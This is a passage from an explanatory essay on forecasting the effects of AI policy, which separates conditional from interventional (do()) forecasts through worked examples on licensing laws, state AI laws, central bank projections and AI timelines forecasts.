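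An operator that answers only policy questions still has some influence, because it chooses which policies to ask about and accurate answers may change the vote. But that influence comes from information about the law's merits, not from an arbitrary choice between two self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Learning about a law without precedent

All of this assumes that the predictor answers do() questions correctly. Bengio and colleagues require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, much as the same laws of physics apply at all times. The predictor may still be unsure which mechanism is at work.

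An AI predictor's answers about a licensing law for frontier AI are easiest to defend when they concern small-scale effects, such as how companies respond to inspections or how an agency behaves when it is short of staff. Regulators have licensed drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, and the predictor could learn about these effects from those cases. It is much less clear how the effects combine when the licensed product can copy itself or help its developer evade the rules. The predictor could report this uncertainty honestly, but its forecast might then be too vague to help.

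Reactions to the predictor's own forecasts are even harder to predict. The system releases its answers after the data it learned from was collected, so it has to infer how legislators will react to them from reactions to polls, economists or earlier AI systems. Suppose it predicts that legislators will follow its forecast and releases 80%, but they distrust AI and ignore it. The law's chance of passing stays at 30%, so the forecast is 50 percentage points too high, even though it satisfied the consistency condition inside the predictor's model.

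More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose records from many countries like the one with the confounded legislature show incidents in 33% of cases with the law and 20% without it, but don't include how dangerous the technology was. One explanation is that danger leads legislatures to act and the law lowers the risk from 35% to 22.5%. Another is that adoption of the law has nothing to do with danger, and the law raises the risk from 20% to 33% by driving developers to places with weaker oversight. Both fit the records perfectly. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind for every method that learns only from observations, however many it has. Conversely, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model with correct causal knowledge can still answer interventional questions wrongly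 if it has inaccurate estimates of how common things are.

An honest predictor that assigned equal probability to the two explanations would average them. It would put the risk at 27.75% with the law and 27.5% without it, which suggests almost no effect, even though each explanation implies that the law changes the risk by about 13 points, in opposite directions. A legislature would learn more from seeing the two explanations separately. The Scientist AI is supposed to make this possible with a component that proposes explanatory statements, to which the predictor assigns probabilities.

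Bengio and colleagues' dataset could include the results of other people's experiments as well as passive observations. They require it to become informative enough, as it grows, to show everything about the true causal model that can be learned from observable facts. But nobody has run an experiment that randomly assigns AI licensing laws to countries, so the dataset cannot include such results. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that accurate evaluation of questions about the system's own possible answers "remains an open problem". The July paper makes correct answers to such questions a requirement of training, but it reports no experiment in which a predictor met that requirement. Its formal language doesn't yet contain the do() questions, and the paper leaves open whether the guarantees hold when several such predictors interact.

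### Tests of language models

*CausalT5k* (2026) tested whether existing AI models distinguish between observing and intervening, using 1,360 cases in which a correlation suggested a false causal claim. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly accepted the claim in 17.3% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 15.1%, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. Stronger models generally did better, though not in strict order. However, a model that rejected every causal claim would have scored perfectly, so the test did not measure whether models can recognise true causal claims, which a policy predictor must do to identify laws that work.

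Some correct answers may come from memory. *Caliper* (2026) compared five models' answers to original and reworded questions. On questions about whether one thing causes another, average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.3% after rewording. According to the paper, this may be because the models had memorised familiar claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Accuracy on two kinds of observational question stayed at about 50%, but it had little room to fall if guessing already gives 50%. The drop on causal questions is a bad sign for questions about new AI laws, which have no familiar results to memorise. The models were small, though, and larger ones may do better.

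Models also use the wrong kind of evidence when the right kind is available. *RAudit* (2026) found that some models cited historical trends in support of an intervention even when the case described a randomised trial. Others recognised that "other factors" might explain a correlation but could not name the confounder, which a legislator would need to know.

Writing do() into a question may not be enough to get an interventional answer. *DoTime* (2026) tested forecasting models on simulated data that changed over time, and measured how much better each predicted the direction of change under intervention than under observation. Two models trained on observational data did no better under intervention (−0.01 for both), even when given the value that the intervention had set. A model trained on simulated interventions did better by 0.08. This supports LawZero's requirement to train on interventional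 questions, although one of the observational models had the highest accuracy of the three under intervention.

Another approach resembles the division between predictor and scaffold. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves that language models adapted in common ways have limited ability to distinguish causal diagrams that produce similar data. The proposed method leaves the model unchanged and asks it simple questions, such as whether setting one variable would change another. A separate program uses the answers to update the probabilities of the possible diagrams. On puzzles with up to 24 variables, this approach outperformed two fine-tuning methods by an average of 24%. The program can correct for some wrong answers but can't supply causal knowledge that the model lacks.

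These tests concern drugs, diseases, simulated data and abstract puzzles, whereas the consistency condition requires a correct prediction of what people will do after reading the predictor's own forecast. A developer could test this on small, repeated questions by publishing randomly chosen figures as forecasts and comparing readers' reactions with the reactions the predictor predicted, but some of those forecasts would have to be wrong by the predictor's own estimate.

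## How policy forecasts can be checked when only one branch happens

A developer can test a predictor on small, recurring questions, but a legislature decides on a licensing law once. If the law passes, nobody finds out whether a serious incident would have happened without it, so the forecast for the branch without the law can't be scored. Banks have a similar gap in their records. Fybish and Susnjak point out that the data a lender collects after adopting a model may cover only the loans it approved. A lender can approve a few risky applicants to see what happens, but a country can't both pass a law and go without it.

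Boeken and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right for every branch that could still happen once the forecast is published, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the branches that no longer could. The forecast itself can determine which branches remain possible. For example, if a predictor overstates the risk of passing a law and legislators drop the bill in response, her error never appears in her record.

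Even for the branch that happens, a single outcome is a weak test of the forecast. A serious incident after the law passes would be unsurprising whether the risk was 22.5% or 33%. A grader would need outcomes from about 80 similar laws to tell those two figures apart, the number at which the gap is twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in an average).

### Calibrated forecasts that mislead

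Suppose the grader has records of thousands of such proposed laws, all from legislatures that tend to act when danger is high. As in the earlier example, incidents follow 33% of the laws that passed and 20% of those that did not pass. A predictor who always gave those two figures would be perfectly calibrated, even though the figures make an effective law look harmful.

A predictor who gave the interventional figures of 22.5% and 35% would have an average Brier penalty of 0.207, worse than her rival's 0.191. A government that hired forecasters by their scores would therefore drop her, even though it needed the interventional figures.

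Forecasts can have a good accuracy record even when they cause harm. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of death. When the estimated risk is high, staff may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The forecast counts as correct even if treatment would have saved the patient.

The records put bounds on the law's effect. In the 1,000 futures of the earlier example, the law passes in 500, and 165 of those have an incident. Nobody knows what the law would have done in the other 500. If it would have prevented every incident there, the interventional risk with the law is 165 in 1,000, or 16.5%. If all 500 would still have had an incident, the risk is 66.5%. By the same reasoning, the risk without the law is between 10% and 60%. The law could therefore lower the risk by up to 43.5 percentage points or raise it by up to 56.5, and more records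 of the same kind would not narrow this range.

### Assumptions that identify an effect

Getting a single figure for the law's effect requires an assumption about how the law came to pass. In statistics, data "identify" an effect if only one value of it fits both the data and the assumption. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) gives several conditions under which the difference between two conditional predictions equals a causal effect. Some of these conditions, such as the policy being random, require no adjustment to the predictions, while others require both predictions to also condition on measured variables.

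If a lottery decided which jurisdictions adopted the licensing law, comparing adopters with the rest would reveal its effect, as with the coin toss in the earlier example. The comparison would still be valid only if one jurisdiction's law didn't change the risk in another. A researcher would also need about 400 jurisdictions, half with the law and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in risk from 35% to 22.5% at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly twice the number of countries in the world.

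A threshold in a rule can take the place of a lottery. Suppose the law covers only companies that spend more than $100 million on training a model. A company that spends $101 million probably differs little from one that spends $99 million, so a difference in their safety records would be evidence of the law's effect. This assumes that nothing else changes at $100 million and that companies don't hold their spending just below it to escape the law. The estimate applies only to companies near the threshold.

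Close votes also create a threshold. States where the bill passed by one vote should resemble states where it failed by one vote, if nobody can manipulate the result of a close vote. Comparing them estimates the effect of a law that passes by a single vote, as in the earlier question, so it would understate what a law with broad support could achieve.

When jurisdictions adopt a law at different times, researchers can compare changes instead of levels. Suppose the states that adopt the law go from 10 minor incidents a year to 12, while the others go from 6 to 11. The adopters' total rose by 2 and the others' by 5, so the law appears to have prevented 3 incidents a year. This assumes that both groups would have seen the same rise without the law. The assumption fails if states adopted the law because they saw danger growing faster there. If the adopters' total would otherwise have risen by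 7, the law actually prevented 5 incidents a year.

The remaining option is to measure the confounders and compare cases in which they are similar, as in the earlier adjustment for the safety report. This fails if the records omit anything that influenced both the vote and the risk.

Without a comparison group, some researchers extrapolate from the period before the policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses this method to grade forecasts about five policy changes affecting Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system on a Chinese social network. A statistical model estimates how much activity there would have been without each change. Actual activity more than 20% above the estimate counts as an increase, more than 20% below it as a decrease, and anything in between as stable. AI models and 12 people familiar with the system answered the same 40 questions. The grades are only as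 accurate as the model's estimates, and the method counts the effects of anything else that happened at the same time as effects of the policy. The 40 questions come from five policy changes and overlapping periods, so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests.

### What past forecasts reveal about their own influence

The forecast's own influence is just as hard to observe, because the predictor publishes one number and nobody sees what would have followed another. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when records of past predictions reveal this influence. They consider a model that makes a prediction ŷ about each of many people from their features x, and want to know

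E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for people with those features if someone set the prediction to ŷ.

In a hypothetical example of the difficulty, a regulator inspects AI companies and publishes a forecast of two minor incidents at each company for every fault it found there. The companies then average two incidents per fault. Perhaps each fault causes two incidents and the forecast has no effect. Or perhaps each fault would cause three without a forecast, but each forecast incident alarms the company enough to prevent half an incident. Both explanations fit the records equally well. But if the regulator halved its forecasts, companies would still average two incidents per fault under the first explanation and 2.5 under the second.

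Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that no amount of such data can settle the question if the features fully determine the prediction and nothing else is known about how the features and the prediction affect the outcome. They also give three conditions under which such data are enough.

1. The predictor adds some randomness, so people with the same features receive different predictions. The records then cover any new prediction rule whose outputs the old rule sometimes produced.
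2. The prediction rule is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes. If faults cause incidents in a straight line but the regulator's forecasts follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the forecasts. This assumes that the forecast's effect is proportional to the forecast and adds to the effect of the faults.
3. The predictor reports categories such as "low risk" and "high risk". Outcomes then jump where the category changes, while the direct effect of the features is smooth. Here too the two effects must simply add together.

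An experiment tested these conditions with real Census data on people's features and simulated effects of predictions on income. A second model learned from records made under one prediction rule, then forecast outcomes under another. When the old predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, including them in the records increased the second model's error. Under each of the three conditions, including them let the second model match a model trained directly on data from the new rule. A small amount of randomness was enough, and the method didn't need especially large datasets.

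Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. A public forecast about a law fits that assumption badly, because every legislator and company can read it. Randomising predictions is also unattractive. They point out that a bank would have to assign interest rates at random, and lending regulations are an obstacle to that. Their advice to record what the predictor published still applies to forecasts about laws, because nobody can study a forecast's influence later without that record.

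*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing directly whether predictions influence outcomes, by giving different groups different predictions and checking whether their outcomes differ. It finds that with too few such interventions, a real influence can't be distinguished from none. In the earlier example of companies that react to forecasts, the risk with the law was 22% after a forecast of 5% and 17.5% after a forecast of 50%. A researcher would need about 1,200 laws in each group to have the same 80% chance as before of detecting that difference.

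Errors can also accumulate when a predictor learns from outcomes that its earlier forecasts affected. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how to calculate the resulting uncertainty. In the self-defeating incident forecast, an error of 8 points in one forecast shifts the risk being forecast in the next round by 1 point, on top of any new sampling error. Uncertainty ranges that leave out this carried-over error can contain the true value much less often than they should, even after repeated retraining. Gao and colleagues measure how strongly the data respond to the deployed policy by making small changes to it. Their method works with only a few rounds but needs many observations in each, which could come from a school system but not from a national AI law.

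### State AI laws as natural experiments

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 requires audits from 2028. In principle, this is staggered adoption, with most other states as a comparison group. Neither law has produced results yet, and several features of the industry will make any results hard to interpret.

The laws apply to the developers of the most capable models, and the same few companies sell to customers in every state. Suppose these companies make their models safer to comply with New York's law, and the risk of a serious incident falls from 35% to 22.5% across the country. Texans use the same safer models as New Yorkers, so a comparison of the two states shows no effect. Comparing companies doesn't help if every frontier developer is subject to the law. A developer just below a size threshold could be compared with one just above it, but serious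 incidents are more likely to involve companies far above the threshold.

That leaves a comparison of the same companies before and after the law. But both the models and the companies' own safeguards will have changed between 2026 and 2028, and the companies will have been subject to New York's rules for a year by the time audits begin in Illinois. A drop in incidents might be due to the audits, a delayed effect of New York's law, or neither.

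Serious incidents are rare, and asking whether one will happen anywhere in the country by 2029 gives a single answer that can't be used to compare states. Researchers could count minor incidents instead, but a law that improves reporting will raise the recorded number even if it lowers the true number. They would learn more from narrower outcomes that they can observe in the same way before and after the law takes effect, such as how quickly a company fixes a fault that testers report.

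Results from one state may not apply elsewhere either. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a job centre whose model is trained on Bavarian data that earlier predictions have altered. The model may not work for all of Germany, where people will also react to its predictions. The paper proves limits on the error in such cases, provided reactions change continuously with the predictions. A legislature whose support for a bill jumps once the forecast reaches 50% would violate that assumption.

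### How accurate such forecasts have been

No published study appears to have scored interventional forecasts of AI policy. The closest evidence comes from conditional forecasts about AI that nobody has scored yet and from forecasts of randomised trials, mostly on subjects other than AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute has done much of the work on conditional questions about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, and used the interviews to write 75 questions about events that might change people's minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions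 on forecasting platforms.

"Informative" here means that the forecasters expected to change their estimates more, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy. The estimates are also evidential. For example, one question asks whether developers will have to spend more than $5 million disabling an AI system that has sought power. A forecaster could become more worried after such an event without thinking that disabling the system causes extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters update as they expected to, but forecasters could do so and still be wrong about the risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version with four pairs of conditional questions, runs until July 2100.

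Another study from the institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical capabilities. Even if models reach those capabilities, scoring the forecasts will be slow, because a year without such an epidemic is almost as likely under the higher estimate (98.5%) as under the lower one (99.7%).

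Forecasts of randomised trials are much easier to score, because the trial itself estimates the effect of an intervention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a 2025 trial that tested whether access to AI models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. A trial of laboratory skills can't test that forecast about outbreaks, which is the one policymakers care about.

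*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the largest test of AI predictors on causal questions. Vivalt gave AI models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked the models to predict the effects. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all first released after the relevant models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, could be tested on only the 862 questions from the latest 21 papers. Its average error was 0.098 standard deviations, and the median was 0.053. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens 35% of the time, an error of 0.098 is about 4.7 percentage points. The model's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

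The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Vivalt can't entirely rule out that a model had been exposed to some results, though the forecasts still beat the averages after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those forecast most accurately. She also notes that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast.

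This is good evidence that AI models can predict causal effects, but most of it comes from experiments on many similar people or groups. Only two of the initial 39 papers used no randomisation. They studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. These policies are closer to a licensing law than most of the trials are, but they still cover many schools and shoppers. Participants also never read the models' forecasts, so the study doesn't test how well models predict when their forecasts change what people do.

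### Checking whether the answers fit together

A grader who can't wait for outcomes can at least check whether a predictor's answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) introduced such tests for AI forecasters, including whether their conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended them to ten kinds of check. For the licensing law, one of these would be

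P(L) × P(H | L) = P(L and H)

A predictor who gives the law a 50% chance of passing, and an incident a 33% chance if it passes, must give a 16.5% chance to "the law passes and an incident follows" to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent answers. They count a violation as a failure if it is at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

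OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 41% of question sets from forecasting platforms and 66% of those from news articles. Across the models tested, the size of the violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions, so models that handled conditional probabilities badly also tended to forecast badly. This is partly because better models do better at both. Another check, whether the forecasts for the two branches average out to the unconditional forecast, had correlations of only 0.20 and −0.11. Correcting a model's answers to make them more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

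These checks don't detect confounding. The misleading forecasts of 33% and 20% pass all of them because they are correct conditional probabilities. A predictor who gives the interventional 22.5% as her answer to "if the law passes" fails the check above, because half of 22.5% is 11.25%, not 16.5%. A grader therefore has to know which question she was answering before calling her inconsistent. Interventional answers need different checks. With these numbers, the risk if someone imposed the law must be between 16.5% and 66.5%, whatever the confounders are, which rules out an answer of 10% but not one of 60%.

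## What a decision maker can use

Which forecasts a decision maker needs depends largely on whether she controls the policy. If she does, she needs to compare the interventional forecasts of what would happen if the law were passed and if it were not. She can ignore the chance that it will pass. If she doesn't control the policy, she often needs to know that chance as well, and the predictor can still influence it.

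### A legislature choosing its own law

Suppose the licensing law would cost $10 billion in compliance and delayed products, and a serious incident would cost $100 billion. The interventional forecasts are 22.5% with the law and 35% without it, so the expected costs are

with the law: $10 billion + 0.225 × $100 billion = $32.5 billion

without the law: 0.35 × $100 billion = $35 billion

The legislature should pass the law. Neither line of the comparison includes the law's chance of passing, so the result would be the same whether a news report put that chance at 10% or 90%.

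Because nobody knows what an incident would cost, the break-even point is more useful than the totals. The law is worth passing if an incident would cost more than $80 billion, which is the law's $10 billion cost divided by the 0.125 reduction in risk. The break-even point depends on which of the earlier forecasts applies.

| Situation | Risk with the law | Risk without it | Break-even cost of an incident |
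|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22.5% | 35% | $80 billion |
| Law passes by one vote | 27.5% | 35% | $133 billion |
| After an alarming safety report | 36.5% | 55% | $54 billion |
| After a reassuring safety report | 8.5% | 15% | $154 billion |

The conditional forecasts put the chance of an incident at 33% with the law and 20% without it. A legislature that mistook this difference for the law's effect would find no break-even point, because the law would appear to cost money and increase the risk. The calculation also assumes that the law changes only the chance of an incident. If the law also made incidents 20% less costly, the total cost with the law would fall from $32.5 billion to $28 billion.

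The law's chance of passing doesn't help a legislator decide how to vote, even though she controls only one vote among hundreds. Her vote matters only if the others are evenly split. If she then votes for the law, it passes by one vote, and the risk is 27.5%. The expected cost is $37.5 billion with the law and $35 billion without it, so on these figures she should vote against it, even though the law would be worth passing with broader support. The chance of passing may help her decide how hard to campaign for that support, which would make the law more effective as well as more likely to pass.

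### People who have to live with the result

An AI company doesn't decide whether the law passes, but it may have to prepare for it. Suppose setting up the required testing now would cost $50 million, and being unprepared if the law passed would cost $100 million in delays. The company should prepare if the law has more than a 50% chance of passing. This decision doesn't depend on the risk of an incident, and a forecast that assumes the law passes doesn't help with it. In the legislature whose members join the side they expect to win, published forecasts of 10% and 80% would both be correct, and the company should prepare only if the 80% forecast is published. Its preparations may then affect the vote, since a company that has already paid to comply has less reason to lobby against the law.

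An emergency agency has a similar problem. It can build a response centre for $3 billion, which would prevent $10 billion of damage in a serious incident, so the centre is worth building if the overall risk of an incident is above 30%. If legislators have no evidence of their own about the danger, the risk is above 30% when the law has less than a 40% chance of passing. The agency should then build if the forecast chance of passage is 10%, but not if it is 80%.

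The agency may not need that forecast if it can wait for the vote. Suppose it would then build the centre only if the law failed, and building in a hurry would cost $3.2 billion. Compared with building now, waiting costs $200 million more if the law fails and saves $750 million if it passes. An agency that distrusts every forecast of the vote can therefore wait without losing much. Only decision makers who must commit before the vote need a forecast of whether the law will pass.

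Suppose a foreign government could build the same centre for itself but has no evidence about the danger. The legislature voting on the law tends to act when danger is high, so the conditional risks are 33% if the law passes and 20% if it fails. The foreign government should build the centre if the law passes and save its money if the law fails. If it used the interventional figures of 22.5% and 35% instead, it would do the opposite in both cases.

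If the foreign government must decide before the vote, it can estimate the risk as 20% plus 13 points multiplied by the law's chance of passing, which exceeds 30% once that chance is above 77%. But this works only if whatever raised the chance left the two conditional risks unchanged. Suppose a published forecast persuades legislators at both levels of danger, so that the law now passes 95% of the time when danger is high and 65% when it is low, or 80% overall. The formula gives a risk of 30.4%, so the foreign government builds. The true risk is 23.9%, because the law reduces the risk and is now more likely to pass. An outsider therefore needs to know both how likely the law is to pass and why that chance has risen.

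### What central banks assume about interest rates

For decades, central banks have published projections that are conditional on something they control. A chart in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026 Press Conference* (2026) shows inflation returning to the 2% target that year, "conditional on market-implied path for Bank Rate". Bank Rate is the interest rate the Bank sets, and the market-implied path is the one traders seem to expect, judging by financial market prices.

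The projection holds the traders' path fixed. If projected inflation stays above 2%, the Bank has a reason to set higher rates than traders expect. Readers can easily mistake the projection for a promise to follow the path, or for the Bank's forecast of its own decisions. The Bank also has to avoid the mistake that makes the licensing law look harmful. Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often occur together, and a projection built on that correlation would make cutting rates look like a way to bring inflation down.

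Publishing a projection can change the path it assumes. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) reports that after the Bank's April meeting, traders lowered the number of rate rises they expected by the end of the year from three to 2.6, and the chance of a rise in June from 70% to about 60%. They were reacting to the rate decision and the Bank's warnings as well as to its scenarios, so the size of any one effect is unknown. A projection based on the earlier path would still be correct for that path, but a home buyer choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage would need a new forecast of rates.

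That April, the Bank of England dropped its single forecast and published three scenarios because of the war in Iran. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month explains that monetary policy can't influence energy prices, but that the right policy depends on how large the shock is, how long it lasts and how it spreads through the economy. In Scenario A, according to Reuters (2026), oil and gas prices follow the futures markets, households cut their spending sharply, and inflation rises to just above 3.5% late in 2026, then falls.

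Two members of the Bank's rate-setting committee then used the scenarios to say what they would do, without having to say which scenario was most likely. investingLive (2026) reports that in May Swati Dhingra thought the Bank could avoid raising rates if Scenario B, the moderate case, took place. Sarah Breeden said a prolonged conflict with strong knock-on effects would require a quick and possibly forceful response.

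By July the Bank of England had returned to a central projection, with two scenarios alongside it. Its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) states that the market path was taken from the 15 working days to 20 July, and warns that the projections don't reflect the full distribution of outcomes. Averaging them to get a forecast would ignore that warning.

A legislature could separate what it decides from what it has to react to. It might ask what effect a licensing law would have if a rival government copied the law, ignored it or subsidised its own developers, and plan a response to each case. It could also date every assumption.

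### Budget baselines and climate scenarios

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, uses a baseline that assumes current laws stay as they are, including their expiry dates, so that every bill has the same starting point. The income tax cuts of 2017 were due to expire after 2025, so for years the baseline included the revenue from their expiry, although few people expected Congress to let them all lapse. Congress extended most of them in 2025, so anyone who had read the baseline as a prediction of the deficit would have been too optimistic.

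The choice of baseline is political. When the Senate debated extending the tax cuts, its Republican leaders measured the bill against a baseline in which the cuts continued, which removed most of its estimated cost. Forecasters of AI governance could measure each federal proposal against current law, including state laws already due to take effect, such as New York's. Without that baseline, a proposal's supporters could compare it with a world that has no AI rules, and its opponents could compare it with one in which companies adopt the same precautions voluntarily.

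Climate scientists usually assume a path of emissions and estimate the warming that would follow. They have mostly not assigned probabilities to these paths, partly because emissions depend on decisions that their readers have not yet made. Some readers supply the probabilities themselves. For years, many treated the highest-emissions scenario as "business as usual", and others treat every scenario as equally likely.

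A government choosing its emissions policy can use scenarios without probabilities, but an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs the probabilities, because she can't choose the world's emissions and must plan for some mixture of the emissions paths. In AI governance, the emergency agency is in the same position as the engineer. It would need someone to assign probabilities to the scenarios, preferably in a separate publication, so that legislators don't mistake them for part of the case for or against the law.

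The shared set of scenarios is a more useful thing to copy from climate science. Dozens of modelling groups use the same emission paths, so differences in their results come from the models rather than from different assumptions about emissions. AI forecasters mostly write their own conditions or leave them out.

### AI timelines with a condition attached

Until 2026, the AI Futures Project did not make clear whether its timelines allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as one imposed by a government. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but its forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. In its second timelines update of 2026, the group announced that its dates would from then on assume that AI progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

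In the previous update, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. An AI system counts as an Automated Coder if a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A reader asked in the comments what explained the difference. Some of it may have come from different assumptions about politics, but readers could not have told this from the published medians.

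The group considers the new condition more informative than weighing various levels of slowdown. That is right for a legislature, which wants to know what it would face if it did nothing. But a student choosing a career needs to know when the technology will actually arrive, so she still has to estimate the chance of a slowdown.

It also matters how the forecasters read "if". Suppose the technology is equally likely to be fast or slow, and an Automated Coder arrives by 2028 with a probability of 80% if it is fast and 20% if it is slow, provided nobody intervenes. Governments intervene 60% of the time if it is fast and 10% of the time if it is slow. If someone ruled out intervention from outside, the chance of arrival by 2028 would be 50%. Among the futures in which governments happen not to intervene, it is only 38.5%, because a lack of intervention suggests that the technology was slow and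 alarmed nobody. (These numbers are invented.)

The group's method is closer to the interventional reading. In its simplest model, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. He does not use the absence of a slowdown as evidence about the technology in this calculation. The forecasters then adjust the full model's results by judgement. Brendan Halstead, for instance, cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, mainly because of factors the model omits, and none of the reasons he gives is an inference from governments' inaction.

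"As fast as is technically feasible" is still not a policy anyone could adopt. A government can decide not to intervene, but companies may slow down anyway, as Anthropic did when it delayed training. Taken literally, that delay made the condition false, so a late Automated Coder would no longer count against the forecast. The group's November wording, which excluded only a "substantial deliberate slowdown", is easier to satisfy but leaves "substantial" undefined.

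A change in the same update is more helpful to legislators. The model now explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, which the group says lets it predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. A user can lower that amount and compare the resulting dates, and so ask an interventional question about something a government could do.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further and assumes a whole programme of government action. It recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario as a wish list and a positive vision. The scenario could still help an American president who wanted to know what might follow from the plan, but the deal also needs China's consent, which no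 American president controls.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's authors give it or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He also thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn against people. If we use 50% as a stand-in for the risk without the plan, a president who could bring the plan about would compare 15% with 50%. For someone with no influence over the plan, the overall risk would be between 43% and 48%, depending on how likely the plan is to happen.

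Those figures are rough, since a catastrophe and AI systems turning on people are different events. It is unclear whether the 15% is evidential or interventional. Two rivals might sign such a deal because they are unusually competent or because something has frightened them, and the remaining risk would differ between the two cases. The 5–20% is the figure the forecasters can most influence, because they published the plan to make that outcome more likely.

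Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to reduce misalignment risk. He estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7% with the most will and 75% with almost none. Each level of political will includes many policies, and a high level may itself be a sign that AI has become visibly dangerous, so the 68-point gap is not the effect of any particular law.

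### Several policies at once

Ten yes-or-no policies make 1,024 combinations. If their effects added up, 11 forecasts would be enough, one with no policies and one for each policy alone. If any pair could also interact, it would take 56. Legislatures often get separate forecasts for separate bills, which amounts to assuming that the effects add up.

Suppose the legislature is also considering a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. The licensing law's cost is still equivalent to 10 points of risk, and the cap's is equivalent to 5. Because the two policies prevent many of the same incidents, together they reduce risk by less than the sum of their separate effects.

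| | Risk | Cost of policies, in points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35% | 0 | 35 |
| Law only | 22.5% | 10 | 32.5 |
| Cap only | 25% | 5 | 30 |
| Both | 20% | 15 | 35 |

Suppose a law and a cap are each worth adopting alone, but adopting both leaves the country no better off than adopting neither. If one committee decides on the law and another on the cap, each could rely on an accurate forecast that assumes the other policy fails, and both policies would pass. Each forecasting question should therefore state what happens to the other policy. Ten policies can be combined in 1,024 ways, but forecasts for all of them are unnecessary because usually only a few packages have enough support to pass. Someone still has to decide which ones those are.

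### Several governments, one predictor

Forecasts can become self-fulfilling again when two governments consult the same predictor, even if each asks only about its own law. Suppose AI developers can move to whichever country has no licensing law. The worldwide risk is 35% if neither country adopts one, 30% if only one does, and 15% if both do. Each government thinks its law is worth adopting only if it lowers the risk by more than 10 points.

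The predictor has to tell each government what the risk would be if it adopted the law, which depends on whether the other government adopts it too. Suppose she tells both that the risk would be 15%, because the other country will also adopt the law. Adopting then lowers the risk by 15 points, so both governments adopt, and her answers are correct. If she instead tells both that the risk would be 30%, because the other country won't adopt the law, adopting lowers the risk by only 5 points. Neither government adopts, and nothing that happens contradicts her. Either pair of answers can hold up because neither question specifies the other country's policy.

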